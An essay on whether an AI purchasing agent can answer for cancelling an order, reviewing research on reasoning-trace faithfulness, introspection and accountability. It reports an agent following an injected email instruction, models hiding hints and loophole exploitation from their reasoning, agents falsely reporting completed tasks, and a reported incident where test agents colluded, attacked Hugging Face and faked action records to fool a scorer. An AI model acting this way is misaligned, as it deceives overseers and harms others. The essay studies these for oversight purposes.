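In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) distinguish several replies to a demand for an answer. A person can deny that she caused the harm, or say that her role did not require her to guard against it. She can justify the act, or excuse it by showing that blame would be unfair. If she can do none of these, she can acknowledge what she did or apologise.

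A session with only the log and the company's files can consider nearly all of these replies. The log rules out a denial, and the agent's instructions show what its role required. The delivery dates and the contract show whether the cancellation was justified. An apology requires only that the agent made the cancellation and shouldn't have. The exception is an excuse, such as that a convincing email deceived the agent, because the log and files may not show whether the agent acted on the email.

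This helps with the difficulty for Hubbs's view. His petty thief could disavow the theft because he knew he had no justification, but the session didn't know its reason for the cancellation, so it seemed unable to choose between defending and disavowing it. On the fourth view, the choice depends on the supplier's record. If the supplier was late with most of its deliveries, the session can defend the cancellation, and if the supplier was late once, by a day, the session can disavow the cancellation and reinstate the order.

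But Tuesday's session will end too. If it promises never again to cancel an order over a single late delivery, and nobody stores the promise, Wednesday's session may cancel the same supplier's order for that very reason. So under the fourth view, the agent needs little from Monday's record but has to keep a record of its answers.

### When a sound justification is a rationalisation

Suppose the agent cancelled the order because of an instruction in the email. The supplier had also been late with four of its last ten deliveries, and the contract allows the company to cancel after three late ones. Tuesday's session reads the files and replies, "I cancelled because your deliveries were late." It would defend the cancellation on those grounds against any challenge. On the fourth view, the session has answered, even though its reply is a rationalisation because lateness had nothing to do with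 the decision.

The supplier may now spend money on faster deliveries and still lose its next order when another email arrives. The company is also worse off. A weaker justification might have led someone to search the inbox, but this one is complete and accurate, so the company has no obvious reason to look.

A session that looks for a justification will also tend to find one, since most suppliers are sometimes late and most contracts have a clause about late delivery. Finding one is therefore poor evidence of why the agent acted.

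Defenders of the view can reply that "Why did you cancel?" combines two questions, "What justified it?" and "What moved you?", and that the session should say which one it is answering. It could tell the supplier, "Your late deliveries entitled us to cancel, and we stand by that. I don't know whether they were my reason on Monday." It should avoid the word "because" here, since most people would hear it as a claim about what moved the agent.

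The session can also judge the act separately from how the agent decided on it. It can defend the cancellation but add that, if the agent was following an email from someone with no authority, it shouldn't have followed it. This disowns a way of deciding without claiming to know that the agent decided that way, and it gives the company a reason to check.

The reply works, but anyone who makes it gives up the claim that answering is only justifying or disowning the act. The supplier can accept that the company was entitled to cancel and still want to know why it did. On the fourth view, the company can only admit that it doesn't know.

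### Whether a language model can commit itself

Even the modest version of the view requires that the session can make commitments. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models can't. He holds that only an agent that bears commitments can be morally responsible. Such an agent needs states that mean something to it, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, but it hasn't made a mistake. Keshet thinks a language model's text gets its meaning from people in the same way.

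The title refers to how a model writes. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different replies, and Keshet argues that they differ by chance, not because the model chose between them. If the company ran Tuesday's session ten times, it might get seven defences of the cancellation and three apologies, and it would be odd to treat whichever reply it sent as the agent's commitment. Keshet also points out that a model may say in one conversation that people should keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two.

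This argument depends less on sampling than the title suggests. As Keshet notes, the software can also be set to always pick the most probable token, which removes the randomness, and his conclusion would be the same. He also writes that sampling plays no part in training. That is true when a model learns to predict text, but developers also train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a model samples its own attempts and the training favours the successful ones. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that a model's states mean nothing to the model. He supports this claim with older arguments by John Searle and Stevan Harnad that manipulating symbols is not enough for meaning, but many philosophers reject those arguments.

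Fenoglio reaches a similar conclusion without relying on claims about inner meaning. On this account, making a commitment means having a position in a practice where others can challenge you, sanction you and stop relying on your word, and you bear the consequences. People assess what a model writes, but the model has no such position. Better behaviour wouldn't give it one, any more than knowing the law makes someone a judge. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position.

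A company might try to sanction its agent by recording its broken promises and narrowing its permissions after each one. Löhr quotes Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn on an obstacle they found with two earlier language models, LaMDA and Sparrow. They argued that sanctions work as they do with human speakers only if losing credibility is bad for the speaker, and that nothing is good or bad for a system with no interests. The company can restrict what its agent does, but it is less clear that the agent would lose anything.

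In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) asks what a commitment enables a system to do. The paper starts from Akeel Bilgrami's account, on which someone committed to a norm must be ready to criticise herself, or accept criticism, when she falls short of it, and to try to do better. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't show whether someone has a commitment. A person can be committed to fighting climate change, for example, while doing too little about it.

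Fleig-Goldstein doubts that anyone will soon be able to read such states from a model's internals, so he proposes a behavioural test. A system has what he calls a meta-reflective capacity towards a goal if it changes its strategy when its internal limits change, so that it keeps pursuing the goal as well as its resources allow. He argues that a system has a commitment if and only if it has this capacity, and that the limits at which it fails indicate how strong the commitment is.

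The company could try this on its purchasing agent by shrinking the context until the full delivery history no longer fits. An agent that was only following a routine might read as much of the file as it could and cancel anyway. An agent committed to treating suppliers fairly might read the latest deliveries first, or ask an employee before cancelling.

Keshet would presumably say that an agent could pass this test without regarding the norm as its own. He makes the same reply to functionalists, who identify mental states by what they do. No result would change his mind, because the disagreement is about whether commitment is anything more than capacities like these. But if the supplier only wants to know whether the agent will treat it better next time, the test is informative even if Keshet is right.

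Löhr argues from the way people talk to chatbots. Several philosophers treat a chatbot as a proxy through which a person or company makes assertions and promises. Löhr accepts this view for simple orders. If someone orders chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and socks arrive, Amazon owes her an apology. But he thinks the view fails for an imagined Alexa 2.0 that keeps learning from its user. If she asks it to turn on the oven at six and comes home to cold food, Amazon's technicians may find nothing wrong and be unable to give her a reason. Löhr concludes that we must either extend responsibility to such chatbots or accept that they don't really speak, and he prefers the first.

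He seems to assume that Amazon owes no answer if it isn't at fault. But on Kiener's account, the lorry driver had to answer even though he wasn't at fault. Amazon could likewise owe the user an answer for her cold dinner if it had an obligation to guard against such failures. In any case, the cancelled order is more like the chocolate than the oven, because the supplier's contract is with the company.

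### When people have to answer

If the sceptics are right, the session's justification is only a draft, which someone at the company must adopt or reject. The supplier can still ask the agent first. Kropf, in *Should Care Robots Answer?*, argues that people can meaningfully treat care robots as answerable, though not as accountable in the human sense. Suppose a robot refuses to bring a patient his walking stick. The patient needs an explanation at once, and there may be nobody else in the room. If the robot says that a nurse has asked it not to let him walk alone, he can discuss this with the nurse.

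Kropf distinguishes a subjective and an objective side of an answer. The subjective side is the actor's reasons and justifications, and the objective side is how comprehensible and morally good the explanation is. He thinks current robots meet the requirement of sincerity only in a minimal sense. The purchasing session's reply about late deliveries could do very well on the objective side, since it is clear and cites a good reason, but it would still misstate why the agent acted.

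Kiener expects that many people will be answerable when an AI system causes harm, including its engineers, testers and users. Each of them is fully answerable if she contributed to the harm and had an obligation to guard against it, because sharing responsibility doesn't divide it. But the victim can't question everyone, and singling out one person would be arbitrary. Kiener suggests that someone can take responsibility by declaring that others may hold her answerable, which Kiener (2025) also discusses in a book on responsibility and AI. Before any supplier complains, the purchasing company could do this by naming an employee to answer for the agent.

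Baum and colleagues describe what a person in this position answers for. Their example is the head of a research group whose AI secretary handles dozens of messages an hour. She can't check each one without losing the benefit of having an agent. So she sets out in advance what the agent is for, what it may do, what it should consider and when it should check with her, and later she inspects what it did. Baum and colleagues call these instructions her normative agenda.

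If the secretary sends a confidential draft to the wrong person, she may have been unable to foresee that particular mistake, but she could have taken precautions earlier. Baum and colleagues think this is enough to make her answerable. Anyone the agent has harmed can demand an answer from her, even if she can't reconstruct which considerations the agent weighed. A company can therefore owe the supplier an answer, and give one, without knowing why its agent cancelled the order.

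### What people need that the agent's justification can't give

The employee who answers for the purchasing agent still needs to know why it cancelled the order, because the reason affects what she should say and who else should answer. Suppose the agent acted on the email although its instructions told it to ignore such messages. Baum and colleagues would call this a compliance failure, for which the system's provider has to answer, though the company may have to answer too. If the instructions never said who could order a cancellation, the company should have specified this. If the agent cancelled for the lower price, and its instructions told it to save money without mentioning fairness to suppliers, the failure is again in the instructions, but the company needs to change a different line. If the agent correctly applied a rule about late deliveries, nothing failed, and the employee can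 defend the rule.

In each of these cases, the session could correctly say that late deliveries justified the cancellation. To tell the cases apart, the employee needs the text of the emails, the instructions in force on Monday, and any reasoning the agent recorded before it acted.

The employee also needs to see more than one decision at a time. In the research group example, the secretary has a good reason each time it declines a meeting, perhaps because the time is taken or the topic is minor. But over a week, most of the refusals go to students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The secretary could honestly justify every refusal, and the head of the group would still find the pattern unacceptable. Similarly, the purchasing agent might cite lateness for every order it cancels while keeping equally late orders with larger suppliers. The employee could discover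 this only from a record that includes the orders the agent kept.

Some of the evidence must come from a source other than the agent. Baum and colleagues cite tests by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported completing tasks when the state of the system showed they hadn't. If the employee repeats such a report to the supplier, she makes the false claim herself. The record must also be short or organised enough for her to read, since she couldn't use a million justifications that only a machine could get through.

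Baum and colleagues acknowledge that unless the reasons found in an agent's records can faithfully explain what it did, inspecting those records is just rationalising after the event. If the agent wrote "deliveries late" in its reasoning on Monday but would have cancelled because of the email anyway, an employee who trusts that line will give the supplier the same rationalisation as the session, with better evidence for it.

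## Whether recorded reasoning shows what moved the agent

Suppose the company did save Monday's reasoning trace, and it reads: "Four of the last ten deliveries were late. The contract lets us cancel after three. Cancel the order." The employee who answers for the agent now seems to have the agent's reason in its own words. The agent wrote those words before it acted, so it can't have invented them to satisfy the supplier.

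The trace could still mislead her if the text had no effect on the decision, or if it left out what led the agent to write it, such as the email. To test whether the text has an effect, researchers edit, swap or remove it and see whether the action changes. They look for missing influences by planting a cue that changes the agent's answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

### Planting a cue

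The company could plant a cue for the purchasing agent by running it twice on the same files, with the email in the inbox for only one of the runs. If the agent cancelled only in that run, the email made the difference, and a faithful trace would mention it. Researchers do this with large sets of questions, keep the cases in which the cue changed the answer, and count how often the reasoning mentions the cue.

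Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) made the method well known with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 to reason step by step about multiple-choice questions, and added a cue favouring one answer. They either rearranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always (A), or had the user suggest an answer. When the cue pointed to a wrong answer, accuracy across 13 kinds of task fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Of the 426 explanations they read that supported the answer the cue favoured, only one mentioned the cue.

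One question was whether the sentence "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was plausible. Without the cue, the model said it was plausible because Rooney is a footballer and the eighteen-yard box is part of a football pitch. A cue favouring "implausible" changed both the answer and the argument. The model then said the sentence was implausible because "outside the eighteen" probably came from American football or golf.

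Those models reasoned because the prompt told them to, but developers have since trained models by reinforcement learning to reason before they answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested two of these in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They planted six kinds of hint, including a remark that a professor favoured one answer and a message that presented the answer as information obtained without authorisation. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) recounts that further reinforcement learning for correct answers raised the rate but soon stopped helping. Models that learned to exploit loopholes in their training tasks also left this out of their reasoning, although nobody had trained them to hide it from a monitor.

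A trace that omits a cue doesn't always misstate the agent's reason. A run of (A)s may make one option look better to a model without becoming its reason for choosing that option, as position did for the shoppers choosing stockings. But a person could take a professor's opinion as a reason for choosing an answer, or an instruction in an email as a reason for acting. If the agent cancelled because of the email and its trace mentions only late deliveries, the trace omits the agent's motivating reason.

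*Lie to Me* (2026) points out that mentioning planted hints is narrower than being faithful in general. A model might fail to mention a hint and still report its ordinary reasoning accurately. The paper's review of the field also describes research that found frequent unfaithfulness where nobody had planted anything, so the problem isn't confined to artificial tests.

Hints may also be easy to leave out of the reasoning because a model can use one without working anything out. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), Emmons and colleagues (2025) and Sydney Von Arx (2025) found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. An agent that cancelled because of late deliveries would have had to check ten delivery dates against a contract, so its trace would probably show the check. It could obey an email without any such reasoning, so the trace is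 more likely to omit the email than the late deliveries.

### Whether the text does any work

Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested whether models depend on their written reasoning by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or replacing it with filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on the text. The study found signs that larger models relied on their reasoning less. Later work, which *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* reviews, suggests that size matters less than how much calculation the problem requires and how developers trained the model.

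A model may rely on the early part of its reasoning and not on the rest. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared when a model settled on an answer internally with when the answer appeared in its text. Across nine open-weight models and seven benchmarks, the most common mismatch was that the model kept writing after it had settled on an answer. The measure of when a model has settled is indirect and may miss some early leanings. But *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) similarly found that, in agents moving around a grid, preferences among actions settled well before the reasoning ended.

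This matters for Monday's trace because a consideration that the agent wrote down after deciding to cancel can't be what first persuaded it, though it might still have stopped the agent from changing its mind. The employee can't tell from the text when the agent decided, and a point about lateness reads the same whether the agent wrote it before or after the decision.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives a more exact account of what it means for an answer to depend on the reasoning. Call the prompt P, the reasoning C and the answer A. In faithful reasoning, everything in the prompt that affects the answer does so through the text:

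P → C → A

In unfaithful reasoning, there is also a shortcut from P to A. The reasoning is sufficient if it determines the answer, so that someone who had read it would learn nothing more about the answer from the prompt. In the language of information theory, the conditional mutual information is close to zero:

I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

A trace could meet this condition by accident if the model answered straight from the prompt and wrote a matching argument. The account therefore also requires the reasoning to be necessary, meaning that the model needs it to reach the answer.

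An agent could meet both conditions and still leave out its reason. Suppose the email led the agent to write three sentences about late deliveries, and those sentences led it to cancel. Anyone with the trace could predict the cancellation without opening the inbox, and without the trace the agent wouldn't have cancelled. The email influenced the decision only through the reasoning, which doesn't mention the email. The explanation of Rooney's shot may have arisen this way, since the cue changed the argument the model gave.

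### The locked file

An experiment with a small file system shows how strongly an agent's actions can depend on its reasoning. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) asked agents to move every unlocked log file into an archive without touching a locked one. The agent saw which files were locked at the start. Background events then locked or unlocked files, and the agent learned which file had changed but not its new state, so it had to track each file's state itself. They used two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which can act with or without writing reasoning first.

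Reasoning made both models much less likely to target locked files. Without it, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file were aimed at a locked one, compared with 1.4 to 2.3% when it reasoned. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figures were 15.2% without reasoning and 3.4 to 4.8% with it.

To find out whether the agents acted on their written reasoning, Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of histories that differed only in whether a particular log file was locked at the start. Nothing later in the history mentioned that file's lock. Each model wrote its reasoning separately for the two versions. Mouseli and Moayedi then swapped the reasoning between the two versions and looked at the agent's next command. The table shows how often that command moved the file.

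| History | Reasoning written for | Qwen3-8B (114 pairs) | Qwen3.5-9B (104 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| File locked | File locked | 0 | 0 |
| File locked | File unlocked | 43 | 41 |
| File unlocked | File unlocked | 45 | 41 |
| File unlocked | File locked | At most 2 | At most 2 |

The borrowed reasoning led Qwen3-8B to move a locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, even though the history showed that the file was locked and the rules prohibited touching it. That is almost as often as the agent moved the file when it really was unlocked and the reasoning matched. It did so in only 45 pairs because the experiment recorded just one command, and the agent often did something else next. With the reasoning held fixed, changing the history affected whether the agent moved the file in at most two pairs.

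Qwen3-8B's own reasoning reduced rule-breaking more than filler text or a table of the relevant facts did. On another set of saved histories, the model broke the rule in 49% of attempts without reasoning and 6% with its own reasoning. Rows of dots of the same length left the rate at about 47%. An accurate table of every file's lock status, placed just before the command, lowered it only to 32%. Without reasoning, the model often moved a file that the table listed as locked.

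### Why editing one statement changed almost nothing

Mouseli and Moayedi also made a smaller change, reversing only the reasoning's statements about the file's lock, so that "alpha.log is locked" became "alpha.log is unlocked". This changed whether the agent moved the file in only one pair across both models. In the version where the file was locked, no edited trace led either model to move it.

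The edits did have some effect. When Mouseli and Moayedi asked the models directly whether the file was locked, the answers shifted towards the edited value. The edits also raised the probability of the command to move the file, though only about a quarter as much as a full swap did, measured on a logarithmic scale.

The rest of the trace explains why the action stayed the same. In one example, an edited trace from Qwen3.5-9B listed alpha.log as unlocked, but its conclusion read "unlocked (don't touch)" and gave a different file as the only unlocked one. The agent left alpha.log alone. It seems to have followed the conclusion and the plan without rechecking the facts listed earlier. Some of the original facts also survived, because the edits missed statements that used a pronoun or covered several files at once.

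The lock still mattered to the agent. The two histories in each pair differed only in that fact, and the models wrote different reasoning for them and acted differently afterwards. By the time Mouseli and Moayedi edited the statement, the fact had already shaped the plan, which then shaped the action. A better test of a single consideration is to change it, delete everything after it and let the model write the rest again.

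*The belief-action gap in language model agents* reports that editing the agents' reasoning text strongly shifted which action they preferred. But changes in whether their stated beliefs were correct explained only a small fraction of the times they revised their choice.

The swap works less well in some cases. Mouseli and Moayedi repeated it with files whose lock had changed once since the start, so the agent had to work out the current state. Qwen3-8B again followed the borrowed reasoning, moving the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 when it used its own. Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file in only 12 of 303 pairs with borrowed reasoning, compared with 7 with its own. Its own reasoning had made it cautious about moving these files at all, so the swap had little to transfer. Both models are small and come from one developer, and the task is much simpler than office work.

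### A cause of action and a statement of reasons

The file experiment is good evidence that, for the agents and task tested, the reasoning an agent writes can cause what it does next. If the purchasing agent works the same way, it cancelled the order because it had written "Cancel the order."

But the supplier wants to know why the agent wrote that. Mouseli and Moayedi could answer the corresponding question about the locked file because they had built the two histories and knew the only difference between them. The employee has one history, which includes late deliveries, a cheaper rival and perhaps an email, and one trace, which mentions only lateness. The swap shows that an agent will act on reasoning that doesn't fit its situation. But the considerations in the reasoning are the agent's motivating reasons only if they produced the conclusion, and the swap can't show that they did.

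Sometimes a trace does reveal a motivating reason, even a mistaken one. In another part of the experiment, an agent correctly noted that a file was unlocked, and an event later locked it. Even with reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 21 of 75 cases. One of the researchers read all 21 traces and found that in each one the model concluded that the file was unlocked. Each file had changed at least once before, and the model seemed to have confused the new event with an earlier one. If asked why it broke the rule, the agent could truthfully have said that it thought the file was unlocked.

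Mouseli and Moayedi then tested this explanation by numbering the events and telling the agent that each was separate, without revealing any lock's state. In a fresh run, unsafe moves fell from 26 to 13. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes whether a trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects the information the model relied on, from whether it is valid. These traces were invalid, since they reached a false conclusion, but they appear to have been faithful, since changing the cause they suggested changed the agent's behaviour.

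The trace to consult is usually the one the agent wrote just before it acted. Reasoning afresh at each step reduced Qwen3-8B's rule-breaking by about 21 percentage points. When the agent did this, also keeping all its earlier reasoning in view reduced rule-breaking by only half a point, though the effect was somewhat larger in longer runs. If the purchasing agent wrote about late deliveries when it opened the delivery history, then read the email and reasoned again before cancelling, the later reasoning is better evidence of why it cancelled.

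### Reading traces to establish a motive

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outside researchers study about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. Two worked for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one for Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their conclusions.

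The test required each agent to break into a program through one specified weakness, which was impossible for many of them. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, which they were not supposed to do, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Someone with only a log of their actions might well assume they wanted to steal the answers, since they looked for data from other agents' attempts.

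METR concluded instead that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by an interest in how the test's automated scorer worked. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had used the specified weakness, and they hoped to learn how to fool it. METR understands that OpenAI was not running this check. An action log would not have shown the agents' false belief, but they discussed it at length in their reasoning.

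METR had AI analysts read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and label every motive they found. The analysts found an interest in the scorer in 97 transcripts, an interest in solutions or other agents' attempts in 89, and a wish to help other agents in 21. Because most agents had several motives, these counts don't show which motive mattered most. The analysts also picked a main motive for each agent, choosing the scorer for about 60 and solutions or other attempts for about 30. METR thought it was often unclear which of these two was the main motive, since an agent might study another agent's attempt in order to learn about the scorer.

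The investigators had good reasons to write "seemed". They did not have time to check the labels carefully. The AI analysts were running GPT-5.6 Sol, as were about 5% of the attacking agents, and METR found that this model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved, so the investigators couldn't question or rerun it. They could read that an agent was interested in the scorer, but they couldn't test whether it would have joined in without that interest.

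They had other evidence to compare with the reasoning, including the agents' messages to one another about the same projects. One leading agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs in the test, and it seemed to lose interest after others found no connection. One would expect this from an agent with that motive, but this agent's transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have just stopped running.

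The agents' reasoning was in one respect more trustworthy than the record of their actions. The agents expected the scorer to check what they had done, so they worked on ways to falsify their recorded actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked actions, and all the ones METR found were small tests. The agents showed no similar interest in falsifying their reasoning, and one wondered whether anyone was recording it.

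Some of the reasons are also unflattering enough to be credible. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." An agent trying to justify itself could have given a more respectable reason. But this reason might not be the whole explanation. A researcher told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. That training could explain why they joined in so readily, whether or not they ever considered it a reason.

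METR's wording seems about right. An interest in the scorer is the most likely main motive for the group, but the evidence is much weaker for any one agent. Three people spent six days at OpenAI gathering the evidence, with unusual access to the raw reasoning. Most people who want an explanation from an agent will not have that access.

Investigators may find such work harder in future. Researchers call reasoning monitorable if a reader can tell from it what the model is doing. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) notes that reasoning can be monitorable without being faithful. In a September 2026 statement quoted by The Stack, OpenAI warned that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially less monitorable than that of its earlier models.

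### What Monday's trace is worth

Invented figures can show how much the employee should learn from a trace that mentions only late deliveries. Suppose she starts with the same probabilities for the three reasons as before. If the agent acted on lateness, it would very probably have written a trace like this one, so we set the probability of such a trace at 90%. If the agent acted on the lower price, it might have written the trace anyway, perhaps because lateness sounded like a better justification, so we set the probability at 30%. If the agent acted on the email, we set the probability at 60%, higher than for the price, because the models that Chen and colleagues tested usually didn't mention the hints they used.

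| Reason | Probability before | Probability of a trace that mentions only lateness | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late deliveries | 50% | 90% | 0.45 | 68% |
| Lower price | 30% | 30% | 0.09 | 14% |
| Email | 20% | 60% | 0.12 | 18% |

The trace makes lateness more likely and the lower price less likely, but it hardly changes the probability of the email. If agents reliably mentioned what changed their decisions, so that the last two figures in the third column were both 5%, lateness would rise to 95% and the email would fall to 2%. The employee's confidence should therefore depend on how often this model, doing this kind of work, leaves out a consideration that changed its decision. The company can measure that in advance by planting cues.

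What the trace contains is better evidence of the agent's reasons than what it omits. If the agent compares the dates with the contract and reaches its decision only at the end, lateness probably played some part. If the cancellation comes in the first line and the reasons follow, they may be no more than a justification. If the trace had shown the agent treating the email as an instruction, the employee would have good grounds to think that an outsider had influenced the agent, because a model is unlikely to invent such an admission. The trace doesn't mention the email, but that is only weak evidence that the email played no part, so she should still check the inbox.

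## Whether an agent reads its own record better than others do

The employee could also give Monday's log to the purchasing agent and ask why it cancelled the order. Before she relies on the reply, she should know whether it is likely to be more accurate than her own reading of the log or an explanation from another company's model. If it isn't, the agent is explaining the cancellation as an outsider would, even though it says "I cancelled because the deliveries were late."

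To have an advantage, the agent would have to be more accurate about its own reasons than another system with the same evidence. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* with an experimenter who takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She can say correctly whether she has a fever, but so can anyone else who looks at the thermometer. By contrast, a person can tell that she is hungry without watching what she does, as *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) points out. Philosophers call this kind of self-knowledge privileged access.

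In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comsa and Shanahan had proposed a looser test, under which a model introspects if it describes an internal state accurately and that state helped to cause the description. Song and colleagues require the model's way of finding out about its state to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

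They tested this with temperature, a setting that controls how randomly software picks each token. They asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a sentence and then judge whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after writing a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. Models judging another model's sentence did no worse than the model that had written it, and none did better than chance. Temperature was a hard case, however, because software applies it after the model has calculated its probabilities, whereas the purchasing agent's reason for cancelling must have played a part in the model's calculations.

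### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, found an advantage on a different task. They gave a model a hypothetical prompt and asked it to predict a property of its answer, such as the answer's second character or whether it would favour gaining wealth. The model had to reply without writing any reasoning. They fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 70B on examples of its own behaviour, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same kind of examples of Llama's behaviour.

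On new tasks, Llama correctly predicted its own behaviour 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o correctly predicted Llama's 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the advantage didn't come from one model being more capable. But *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) warns that a model may predict itself better than it predicts another model just because the two were trained differently, without any introspection.

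Binder and colleagues suggest that the models work out their answer internally and then read off the property. That would explain why they did poorly at predicting properties of longer responses, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. It would also mean that they could predict what they would do without necessarily having access to the reasons.

Another of their tests comes closer to asking a model for its reasons. Models had to predict whether a hint, or a follow-up question such as "Are you sure?", would change a model's answer. Llama no longer had an advantage in predicting its own behavior. It was right about itself 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

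### Reporting how much each consideration counts

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked models how much weight they gave to different attributes when making choices, much as Morris and colleagues had asked people about homes and films. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose for 100 imaginary clients, including Macbeth, who was looking for a flat. Each client had randomly generated weights for five attributes, such as ceiling height. The training examples included 50 choices per client but not the weights.

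Plunkett and colleagues then asked the models for the weights in new conversations that contained none of their choices. The reported weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini with the weights that best explained the models' choices. For the original models, which hadn't had this training, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense can't explain the result. Training on correct reports for half the clients raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also made the models better at reporting weights that nobody had trained into them.

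This is encouraging for Tuesday's session, which has the same parameters as Monday's if the company hasn't changed models. If the session can accurately report how heavily it weighs lateness against price, it can use that to interpret the log. But a model that usually gives price little weight may still cancel an order to save a very large amount of money.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Learning to choose by certain weights may also have taught the models to state those weights without introspecting. The comparison with the original models doesn't show whether an observer who had seen all the choices would have done as well.

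### Noticing a planted state

Researchers can plant a concept in a model by changing its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey told models that someone might do this and asked whether they noticed an injected "thought", including in some trials with no planted concept. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes detected a planted concept and named it correctly, as when it identified "all caps". It reported the injection before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

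Later work has weakened the case for calling this introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) suspected the models had only noticed something unusual. They added trials in which the prompt pushed a model towards a concept but nobody altered its activations. Four open-weight models often reported an injection in these trials, even when told to distinguish this prompting from an injection. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude model Lindsey had used, because outsiders had no access to its activations. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues, on other grounds, that models can detect an anomaly without being able to identify the concept.

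Even a reliable sense that something was unusual might not have helped the purchasing agent on Monday, because one more email might not seem unusual to an agent that takes instructions by email all day.

### States that are present and decisions that are past

Lindsey's models reported a state while it was affecting them. In Tuesday's session, an agent can't report the state behind Monday's decision this way, because the activations are gone and the log doesn't contain them. The findings of Binder et al. and Plunkett et al. are more relevant to reading a log, since they concern tendencies that last from one session to the next.

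A session that knows its own tendencies could start with better probabilities. For example, if it knows that it rarely obeys strangers' emails, it can lower the 20% we gave to that explanation. But the argument from Hangman still applies to a session that has only the five entries, however well it knows itself.

An agent could have an advantage over other readers when it rereads the full saved conversation that it doesn't have when it reads a log. A model's activations depend only on its parameters and the text it has processed. If the same model rereads exactly the same conversation, including its hidden reasoning, it computes almost the same activations as before, while another model computes different ones.

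Two studies from 2026 tested models with the original question and answer available, and reached different results. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain their answers. Other models then predicted how the first model would answer about a slightly different patient, with and without its explanation. Mayne and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation achieved:

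(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The models' own explanations scored between 11 and 37%. Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The originals scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher in all five families. In the GPT-5 family, the originals scored 35.9% and the replacements 31.7%. Hidden reasoning may explain some of this difference, but the originals also scored higher for the Gemma models, which don't use it.

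The advantage is real but small, since the replacement explanations gave about nine-tenths of the benefit. The other models also seem to have been explaining their own answers, so a model that tried to work out the first model's reasons might have done better.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that models had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour. They studied odd behaviour in ordinary conversations by editing the prompt and sampling new responses. In one case, Gemma gave the wrong range for a function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one after they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether such edits would change their own earlier responses. They also trained each model to predict the other's responses, using the same examples the other had been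 trained on. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*) had found an advantage with the same two models on questions with planted hints. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. The effect may be fragile, or the models may need more training before it appears on such varied material.

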